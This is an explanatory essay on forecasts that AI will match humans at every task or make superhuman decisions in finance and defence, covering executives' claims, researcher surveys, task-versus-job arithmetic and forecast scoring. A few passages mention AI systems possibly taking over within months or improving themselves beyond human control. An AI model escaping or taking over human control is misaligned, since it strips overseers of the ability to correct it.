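# Forecasts of superhuman AI decisions in finance and defence, and of AI that matches humans at every task

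## The claims and the basic terms

Predictions that artificial intelligence will equal or outdo people involve two different claims. The all-tasks claim is that AI will do everything people can do, or at least everything they can do at a computer. The decision claim is that AI will make fast, complex choices better than the people who make them now, in fields such as finance and defence. Either claim could be true without the other. A program could pick trades better than any fund manager but be useless at writing a novel. An AI that matched people at every task might still do no better than a general in a war, since both would be guessing at the enemy's plans.

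### What AI leaders have said

On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk, whose businesses include the developer of the Grok AI models, predicted on the social network X that by the end of 2027 AI will do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level", so long as the task does not involve "shaping atoms", meaning physical work. He was replying to Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel. Musk did not say which humans the AI would surpass or who would check. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), a critical essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reproduces the post in full. The Free Press Journal report *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) adds a list of occupations to the prediction, from coding and legal work to accounting and customer support, but that list comes from a summary of the exchange that circulated on X, not from Musk's post.

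Musk made two other forecasts that summer, which differ in substance from the August one. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, reported that Musk told *The Economist* in July that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years. In September he answered the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued in 2021 that nearly every science would turn into a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called that timeline conservative and wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, "or maybe 2028, at the latest". Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, points out that it is unclear what beating a field would mean. Chollet's fields included chemistry, biology and archaeology, where much of the work is done by hand in laboratories or at excavation sites. Read literally, the September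 forecast includes the physical work that Musk had excluded three weeks earlier, and allows one more year for it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a much more hedged forecast at Davos in January 2025. News reports condensed it to AI surpassing people "in almost everything" within two to three years. But according to The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025), he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he did not know exactly when this would happen or "if it'll be 2027", and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". He gave this rough date only for the first of two stages, in which AI would become "better than almost all humans at almost everything". After that, it would become "eventually better than all humans at everything, even robotics".

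Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, more often talks about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term means AI that matches people across most or all kinds of mental work, unlike narrow AI such as a chess program, which may be unbeatable at chess but can do nothing else. There is no agreed test for AGI. According to The Express Tribune, Altman has defined it as the moment when AI surpasses human abilities in all economically valuable tasks. That definition requires more than matching people, and it excludes tasks that nobody pays for. Some definitions also require that the system work without constant human supervision. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and has called it a "marketing term". He prefers "country of geniuses in a data center", and in an essay of October 2024 he specified that each of these geniuses would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across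 most relevant fields. An AI could meet Altman's definition but not Amodei's, because most paid work does not require a Nobel laureate's ability. The reverse is also possible, since an AI could do brilliant science but be unable to run a kitchen.

Altman's dates have been vague, but they have moved closer through 2026. In a podcast in July he said that AGI was very close and that the model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to a report by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year"). In an interview clip from around the start of September, which Marcus reproduces, he said that a year earlier he had not thought the field was on a short path to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds, but "Now I think it may happen." He told Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, that OpenAI's models "are getting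 superhuman in many of their capabilities". That remark is about many abilities in the present, so it could already be true without telling us much about whether AI will soon have all of them.

Sam Altman went further on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, putting humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, defines the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or comprehend. It has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman gave no date and said he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had used the same word in an October lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, the issue of his newsletter that carries the lecture, thinks it evident that "we're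 in the early stages of the singularity". Neither statement can be judged right or wrong on a given day.

The most carefully argued of the recent statements is *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September 2026 by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reprints its key passages in a commentary with the same title. Pachocki recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". He now has a "strong expectation" that progress could keep up its recent pace until it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with less and less human help. If development stays on its current path, he writes, the next few years are likely to bring systems that improve on today's by at least as much as capabilities have grown since 2023, and that drive more and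 more of their own development. He doesn't predict that AI will do everything. In his view, it "does not need to match or exceed all human capabilities" to become very useful or very dangerous, only to surpass enough of them.

Some independent researchers now give earlier dates than the executives. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report that led many forecasters to revise their views, which Mowshowitz (2026) collects in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, thinks very rapid progress is close. He warns that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, though he does not forecast that they will, and he wants a pause.

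### The doubters

Marcus has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars against predictions of this kind, most recently against the August post, and says that Musk answered neither time. He cites Musk's record, since in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. He also cites what AI still could not do when he wrote on 2 September 2026. He argues that machines still struggle to avoid making things up, which people can usually do, and that they cannot write novels and journalism worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, as the most gifted people can. At the end of 2024 Marcus gave Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, ten sample challenges for AI. Ordinary people could meet some of them and only exceptional people could meet the others. By Marcus's count, AI had solved "approximately zero" of them.

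These are objections to the word "anything". A single task that capable people can do and AI cannot would disprove Musk's August claim, so Marcus needs only a short list of failures. The same list would do little to weaken the claim made by Pachocki, who concedes that AI may lack some human abilities.

When Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots, each several times as productive as a person, Brooks called it a "hallucination". He said that no humanoid robot now deployed comes close to even 1% of a human's productivity. His objection is directly relevant to Amodei's later stage, which includes "even robotics", and to any forecast that machines will take over all jobs, but not to the August post, from which Musk excluded the shaping of atoms.

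Other doubters dispute the speed but accept much of the rest. Sanders reports that many researchers think a sudden takeoff is not close, citing limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world. One such doubter, the researcher Ege Erdil, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, on a podcast in November 2026. According to the host's summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects full automation around 2040. Yet Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and guide a robot in folding laundry at roughly human speed. Both agreed that the world needs a plan in either case.

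### Where decisions come in

None of the forecasts so far mentions trading or military command, so they cover finance and defence only by implication. If AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, it will also choose investments at that level, because buying and selling securities is entirely digital work. Much military planning also happens on screens, though moving troops and firing weapons are physical tasks. Even the longer list of occupations that circulated with Musk's post includes accounting and analysis but not trading or command. Someone who holds the decision claim on Musk's authority is therefore inferring it from a very general sentence.

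Pachocki argues that AI needs to surpass people only at enough things to matter. If so, those things might include making good decisions in one field, which AI could do long before it can do everything else. The claim about superhuman decisions could then come true first, and in some fields but not others.

When AI leaders do talk about decisions, they tend to focus on who should make them. Allen reported that Altman told an international summit in September 2026 that people belong at the centre of "global decision-making" and that "people should run the future, not AI". On the December podcast, Altman called for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, and on how much more intelligent than people it may become, so that people can still understand it and predict what is coming. These statements about authority are compatible with AI being the better decision-maker, and Altman's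 worry about control makes most sense if he thinks it might become one.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its own laboratory. Fortune (2026) covered the company's September account of how AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, were speeding up its research. The agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting that staff used to do for one another. According to OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". When an agent worked on a task for four to eight hours and succeeded, a person had stepped in at least once in most cases, and researchers were delegating very little of their high-level planning. A company can therefore delegate a great deal of work to AI and still make most of the decisions itself, whether because the AI makes worse decisions or because the company does not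 want it to make them.

### The six parts of a claim

Statements like these are hard to compare because each speaker fixes some details and leaves others open. It helps to split any such claim into six parts:

- **Ability:** what the AI will do, and how well.
- **Range of tasks:** the work the claim covers.
- **Human comparison group:** the people the AI will match or beat, who might be average workers, experts in the field or everyone alive.
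- **Deadline:** the date by which it will happen.
- **Confidence:** how sure the speaker is, ideally as a probability.
- **Conditions:** what else has to hold for the forecast to apply.

Here are three of the statements, taken apart in this way.

| Part | Musk, August 2026 | Amodei, January 2025 | Pachocki, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performs at "a superhuman level" | Is "better" than people | Makes further large jumps and drives more of its own development |
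| Range of tasks | "Anything digital" | "Almost everything"; later everything, "even robotics" | Enough human capabilities to matter, not all |
| Comparison group | Not stated | "Almost all humans"; later all humans | Humans in general |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | Perhaps 2027, perhaps somewhat later; none for the later stage | "The next few years" |
| Confidence | "Will", with no probability | Unsure of the date, surer of the outcome | "Strong expectation" that the pace could last; jumps "likely" |
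| Conditions | None stated | None stated | Development continues on "its current path" |
| Wording from | Marcus | The Express Tribune | Mowshowitz |

Whether software is superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with. Software that drafts contracts better than the average lawyer also beats most of the public, since most people can't draft contracts at all, but it may still be worse than the best partner at a leading firm. Musk's post could refer to any of these three comparisons, and the forecast could come true years earlier for one than for another.

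The conditions attached to forecasts have become more important since Amodei spoke at Davos. In September 2026 he called on AI developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models, while predicting that progress "will still seem fast". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026) reports that appeal and Altman's hint at a pact among AI companies to hold back until safety work catches up. Some days earlier, Altman had told Allen much the same, saying he suspected that progress on safety would set the pace from now on. If the companies do slow down, a forecast for 2027 could fail because they chose to delay, and its failure would be little evidence of what the technology could have done by then.

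### Benchmarks, medians and superforecasters

Researchers usually test whether AI has reached a stated level with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might consist of several hundred mathematics problems with known solutions, scored by the share a model gets right. If people take the same test, "superhuman" means scoring higher than those people did. A model with a superhuman score isn't necessarily better than people at work the test leaves out. Musk's "anything digital" covers more kinds of work than any single benchmark does.

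Forecasters who want to be exact about their confidence give probabilities, and often summarise them as a median forecast, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which means he thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after that year, not that he expects it in 2040. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so a few extreme answers barely change it.

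A median also doesn't show how widely a forecaster has spread the odds. Two people may both give 2040 as their median for some event, while one puts the chance of its happening by 2030 at 2% and the other at 25%. For anyone planning the next few years, that difference matters more than the date they share. In the November debate, Patel asked both guests how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would rapidly improve itself until it was more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo said more than 50%, so his median for that event falls before 2029. Erdil said about 20%. Someone who heard only "2040" from Erdil would hardly guess that he sees a one-in-five chance of something so drastic within about two years. Saying that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence in 2027" misleads in the other direction, because it sounds much firmer than "more than 50% before 2029".

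Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, built up over many questions with known outcomes. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead in the 2010s. Volunteers put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events, and the organisers picked out the most accurate forecasters. Many superforecasters are generalists with no training in AI, and experience building AI does not qualify someone as a superforecaster.

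## What "all tasks" means and how the definition moves the date

Two forecasters can agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether it will do everything people can do, because that phrase has several meanings. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, catalogue many of them for the research organisation RAND. The meanings that matter most here form a ladder, from the least demanding to the most:

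1. Most paid mental tasks. AI does more than half of the thinking work that employers pay for, at least as well as the people who do it now. OpenAI's founding charter sets a similar bar, "most economically valuable work", without limiting it to mental work.
2. Every digital task. AI does whatever a person can do through a computer, which was Musk's claim in August. Rare and unpaid tasks count as much as common ones.
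3. Every mental task at top-expert level. AI matches or beats the best human professionals at thinking work of every kind, including learning new skills. The AI Futures Project calls this top-expert-dominating AI, though its definition says "virtually all" tasks, which leaves room for a few failures.
4. Every task, physical ones included. This is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, a term from surveys of AI researchers. The machines must work unaided, and must be both better and cheaper than human workers.
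5. Every occupation. Surveys call this full automation of labour, or FAOL. Machines could carry out any job from start to finish, again better and more cheaply than people.

Small changes in wording can make a claim much stronger or weaker. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most" economically valuable work, but Altman's definition uses "all". Taken literally, "all" includes plumbing and childcare, which puts Altman's definition close to the fourth meaning.

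"Most" is also vague. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used the term HLMI for something easier, a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. If a few common jobs employ most of the workforce, AI could meet the second definition long before the first. The median date their 170 respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. Later surveys kept the term but extended it to every task, so their dates are not comparable with that one. Sarma and colleagues use HLMI in both senses.

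Some definitions don't fit on the ladder. Sarma and colleagues describe one by Hendrycks and colleagues that compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning. A model could score 100% on this scale and still be worse than a good tax lawyer at tax law. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory.

### The AI Impacts survey

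AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about the top two meanings. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, the response rate was 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it less likely to attract people with strong views on AI risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents and checked who had not replied. People with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

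The survey defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For FAOL, it defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, then asked when that would be true of all occupations. Both questions told respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

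The dates below are those by which the respondents as a group saw an even chance.

| Survey year | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, only 1,714 of the AI researchers surveyed gave dates for HLMI, and only 774 gave dates for FAOL. The group also saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, the year of Musk's deadline, and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, which people leave out when they quote only "2047". HLMI is harder to achieve than Musk's August claim because it includes physical work.

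Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs, averaged all the curves, and found that the average reached 50% in 2047. People often call 2047 the median, but it isn't the middle answer in a list of answers.

The form of the question also moved the date, even though the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents named the years by which they gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half received fixed years and named the probabilities. The 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) for the first group and 34 years away (about 2057) for the second.

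Individual respondents disagreed even more. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and pooled the two questions, reasoning that they ask about the same thing. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Adamczewski sensibly recommends quoting a range of years. The pooled date of 2073 is less useful, because if respondents understood the two questions differently, it lies halfway between the dates for two different events and isn't a forecast of either.

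### Newer answers

The 2023 answers predate every current model. OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, and AI has since passed mathematical milestones that the same respondents expected in the 2040s. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". Early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey with dates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That result doesn't show when they expect AI to match humans at every task, because people who expect it in 2030 and people who expect it in 2060 could both favour a pause.

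Other groups have more recently forecast much earlier dates. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of a group loosely characterised as junior AI professionals expected HLMI by 2030. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers between April and July 2026 for *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, and most expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. But "AGI-like" is a looser target than HLMI, and few of these people build AI, so the difference from 2047 may be due to the passage of time, the people surveyed or the definition, among other things.

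The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 defines its target more exactly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. They describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so it is the third meaning on the ladder and requires no robots. They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. This forecast covers a single occupation, and the term means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. All these forecasts are compatible with the view that machines will not be able to do every job until well into the 2040s.

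### Why jobs came out 69 years later than tasks

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, or very nearly. Yet the 2023 survey put the two events 69 years apart, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the even-chance date for full automation of labour (FAOL) was 122 years away. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected the world to have AI that is better at everything and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Probably few did. The survey often gave different random groups different versions of a question, so most respondents never had to reconcile the two dates.

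Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people answering about occupations may have allowed for wars and collapses. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because very few AI researchers can have thought such disruption likely enough to produce the gap. In Adamczewski's tables, respondents who received fixed years gave a median chance of 30% that AI would be able to do all tasks within 20 years, and 2% that it would be able to do all occupations. If disruption alone accounted for the difference, it would have to stop AI from reaching that level in about 14 of every 15 cases where it otherwise would. With averages instead of medians, the chances are 35% and 12%, and the share is about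 two in three.

The other difference is that the FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs. Respondents first said when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who has read only the words "every task".

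An earlier version of the paper, a 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, also suggests that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey's other answers fit this poorly. When asked which jobs would be automated last, respondents most often named work in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). They also expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before the date they gave for HLMI. So physical work doesn't seem to be the reason they put full automation in the next century. Their choice of computing also looks odd beside the forecast by Lifland and colleagues that AI research will be among the first professions that machines take over completely.

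The preprint also suggests that some respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and gave the date by which employers would have replaced everyone. Readers of the survey have made this mistake. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* took the later date as a sign of "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". A report by Sarma and colleagues, which language models drafted and people checked, said that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. If careful readers can miss the instruction, respondents answering a 15-minute questionnaire could have too. This seems the most likely of the four explanations, but nobody has shown how much of the gap it accounts for.

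The gap matters in practice because people tend to quote only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the preprint and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A reader who relied on any of those six would not know that the survey also produced a date of 2116.

### Twenty tasks in one job

Respondents may also have read "every task" loosely, as "nearly every task". A simple calculation shows that there is a large gap between doing nearly every task and doing every job.

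Suppose AI has mastered 95% of all types of task, and each job needs 20 types, picked independently of one another. The chance that AI has mastered any one of them is 0.95. The chance that it has mastered all 20 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So AI can fully do only about 36% of jobs. In another 38% it can do all but one task, and in the remaining 26% there are two or more tasks it can't do. AI would have to master 96.6% of task types to fully do half of all jobs, and 99.7% to fully do 95% of them. The last few per cent of tasks therefore prevent AI from fully doing most jobs, and those tasks may well be the hardest to automate.

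The calculation assumes that the tasks AI cannot do are scattered at random across jobs, but they cluster in certain jobs. If AI cannot handle objects, it fails at many of a plumber's tasks and none of a translator's. This clustering means AI can do more jobs completely for the same overall share of tasks. In the extreme case, all the tasks it cannot do belong to 5% of jobs, and it can do the other 95% completely.

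Conversely, every job might contain one task that AI can't do, such as dealing with a situation that nobody foresaw. AI could then do 95% of tasks but no whole job. So AI that can do 95% of tasks might be able to do anywhere from 0% to 95% of jobs. The 36% figure assumes that the tasks AI can't do are spread randomly across jobs.

Employers can also change the jobs. If AI can do 19 of the 20 tasks in each of 20 similar jobs, an employer might give the 20 leftover tasks to one person and let the other 19 people go. Most of the workers would have lost their jobs even though no occupation had become fully automatable. FAOL is therefore too strict a test to give much warning of job losses.

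### Ability, cost and permission

An AI may be able to do a task but cost more than a person. Even if it is better and cheaper, the law, the employer or the customer may still require a human. Musk's August post concerns only ability. HLMI and FAOL also require the machine to be cheaper, but not that people allow it to do the work. Reports of actual job losses reflect ability, cost and permission.

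Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it starts to change society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Electricity took two to four decades after factories first adopted it to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But better software does not remove legal barriers to its use, such as the rule that a doctor must sign a prescription.

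Four jobs show how much depends on the definition.

A surgeon reads scans, decides whether to operate, and then operates. AI that meets the third definition would plan the operation better than the best surgeon, but might be unable to perform it. The fourth definition requires a machine that can operate and costs less than a surgeon, so a robot that operated perfectly but cost more would not count towards HLMI.

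Judges do almost no physical work. Even if an AI could read the whole file and write a ruling that experienced lawyers preferred to the judge's own, the law would still reserve the decision for a person. The survey's instruction about juries suggests that respondents should ignore this legal restriction, in which case HLMI could arrive while every judge was still human. But a judge's authority may not be separable from the work. People accept a verdict partly because someone answerable for it has heard them. If that is part of judging, the instruction leaves part of the job out of the comparison.

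A night nurse's job shows how automating every task can differ from automating every occupation. The nurse checks monitors, turns patients, gives medicine, calms frightened people and stays ready for emergencies that usually don't come. Suppose there were a separate machine for each of these tasks, each better than the nurse and cheaper per use. The hospital would have to buy all of them and leave most of them idle for most of the night, so together they could easily cost more than one nurse. In that case, every task would meet the definition of HLMI, but the job would not meet the definition of FAOL. A single machine that could do all the tasks would remove this difference.

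Suppose an AI knows the products better than a human salesperson, answers faster and never forgets a client's name, but clients buy more from the human because they like dealing with one. Under the survey's instructions, respondents disregard any advantage that comes simply from being human, so the job counts as automatable. It would not if the test were who sells more. A company that keeps its sales staff for this reason is therefore evidence against having reached AGI as Altman defines it, since selling is an economically valuable task, but not against having reached HLMI.

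## What would make a machine's decisions superhuman

A machine can be better than a person at making decisions in several ways, and doing well in one doesn't guarantee the others. It can decide faster, be right more often, consider more options, or be more consistent in giving the same answer to the same case. It can also be better at choosing what to aim for, which is the hardest of these to measure. A forecast that AI will make superhuman decisions is unclear unless the forecaster says which of these they mean.

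Considering more options helps a machine less than one might expect, because it gains nothing over an expert whose first idea is already the best one. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of fire crews decide how to fight a fire. Most commanders came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and turned to another only if they couldn't fix it. Klein retold the study in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article with Daniel Kahneman, who was better known for showing how badly experts can judge. He and Kahneman point out that chess grandmasters also spot the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often don't consider those moves at all.

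Consistency is a clearer advantage. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighed the 11 test scales. The formulas were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time. Language models don't automatically have this advantage, because they can answer the same question differently on different runs. When Musk's company xAI entered a forecasting contest, it had its model answer each question eight times and averaged the results, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Consistency also does harm when the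 answer is wrong, because the machine repeats the mistake in every similar case.

Past results can't settle which goals a decision should serve. Two directors might agree on every forecast about a merger and still vote differently, because one wants higher profits within two years and the other wants to keep a factory open. A machine could predict the merger's effects better than either director without showing which goal the company should have.

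### When speed makes up for mistakes

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions an hour and gets 1% of them wrong, while a person makes 10 an hour and gets 0.1% wrong. Each right decision earns 1. In an average hour the machine makes 990 right decisions and 10 mistakes, and the person makes 9.99 right decisions and 0.01 mistakes. Which earns more depends on how much a mistake costs.

| Cost of one mistake | Machine, per hour | Person, per hour |
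|---|---|---|
| 50 | 990 − 500 = 490 | 9.99 − 0.5 ≈ 9.5 |
| 99 | 990 − 990 = 0 | 9.99 − 0.99 = 9 |
| 200 | 990 − 2,000 = −1,010 | 9.99 − 2 ≈ 8 |

The machine breaks even when a mistake costs 99, while the person breaks even when a mistake costs 999. The machine is therefore the better choice for picking advertisements, where a bad pick costs little, but a very bad choice for any decision where a mistake wipes out the gains from hundreds of successes.

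The machine's lead also depends on there being 1,000 decisions to make. If only 10 come up each hour, the person earns more at any error cost, because the machine's extra speed goes unused. But the person takes six minutes over each decision, so if an answer is needed within a second, the person earns nothing and the only alternative to the machine is making no decision.

The example treats each mistake as a separate event that does a fixed amount of damage. If a single software flaw causes all ten mistakes at once, they could do much more damage than ten mistakes spread over an hour.

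### What experience can teach

One outcome is weak evidence of who decides better, because a reckless decision can turn out better than a good one. Even in the example, it would be hard at first to tell whether the machine or the person decides better. The machine has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting its first 100 decisions all right, and the person has about a 90% chance. The difference becomes obvious over 1,000 decisions, because the machine will make about ten mistakes and the person about one, but no company makes that many mergers.

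Kahneman distrusted experts and Klein admired them, so they expected to disagree about when experience produces real skill and not just confidence. They settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that signs visible now reliably indicate what will happen later, and people must have a proper chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The second condition depends on the first, because experience gives accurate feedback "only if the task is itself predictable" (Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*).

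Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman had the opposite experience when he assessed candidates for officer training as a young man in the Israeli army. He felt sure he understood each candidate, even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

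The same conditions limit machines that learn from records. A machine can study far more cases than any person and may find patterns that people miss, but it can't find a pattern that doesn't exist or learn from an outcome that nobody recorded. Four decisions show how much these limits vary.

| Decision | Regularity | Feedback | Cases to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess move | Fixed rules | Within hours, and beyond dispute | Millions of games, plus games against itself |
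| A loan | Similar borrowers default at similar rates until the economy changes | Months or years | Thousands, but only for loans the bank made |
| A merger | Each one differs | Years, mixed with everything else that happened | A handful per company |
| Going to war | The enemy hides its plans and adapts | Years, and historians may still disagree | Very few |

Chess is the easiest case for claiming that a machine is superhuman, since anyone can check the claim by playing enough games. Lending is nearly as easy, but a bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. A machine trained on the bank's records therefore has little data on applicants unlike those the bank accepted.

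Nobody can see what a merged company would have earned without the merger, so a track record could show that a machine predicts sales or costs well, but not that it is good at deciding which companies should merge. Kahneman and Klein, however, group warfare with poker, because luck matters a great deal in both but the best moves still reliably improve the odds. The comparison is more convincing for fighting a war, which involves thousands of smaller choices, than for starting one.

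Simulations can supply some of the missing cases. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a simulation of the car industry in which AI "chief executives" designed better products and controlled costs well, but failed when the market changed unexpectedly. The researchers published that result in 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it shows how a machine can look excellent while conditions are stable.

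### How to score a probability

Most decisions depend on a prediction, and predictions are much easier to score than decisions. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster says they will. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the gap, then average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten:

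- Someone who says 70% every day scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21.
- Someone who says 90% on each of the seven wet days and 30% on each of the three dry ones scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.034.
- Someone who says 100% every day scores (7 × 0² + 3 × 1²) ÷ 10 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

The first forecaster has perfect calibration but can't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The second is slightly too cautious but much more useful. The third forecaster's result shows how heavily the score penalises false certainty.

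A Brier score needs many events behind it too. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that they scored 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket. A single race, Iowa, supplied about 40% of that lead. The superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. (Those scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the result was still uncertain.)

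### AI against superforecasters

Tests on past events can overstate an AI's forecasting ability, because its training data may already contain the answers. Researchers call this error look-ahead bias. Web searches can also reveal the answers. One system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on questions that already had answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes that the system's developers acknowledged some leaks of this kind.

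*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by asking only about the future. Some questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, come from prediction platforms. Software generates the others from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. In the first comparison, on 200 questions, expert forecasters beat the best language model by a margin far too large to be due to chance.

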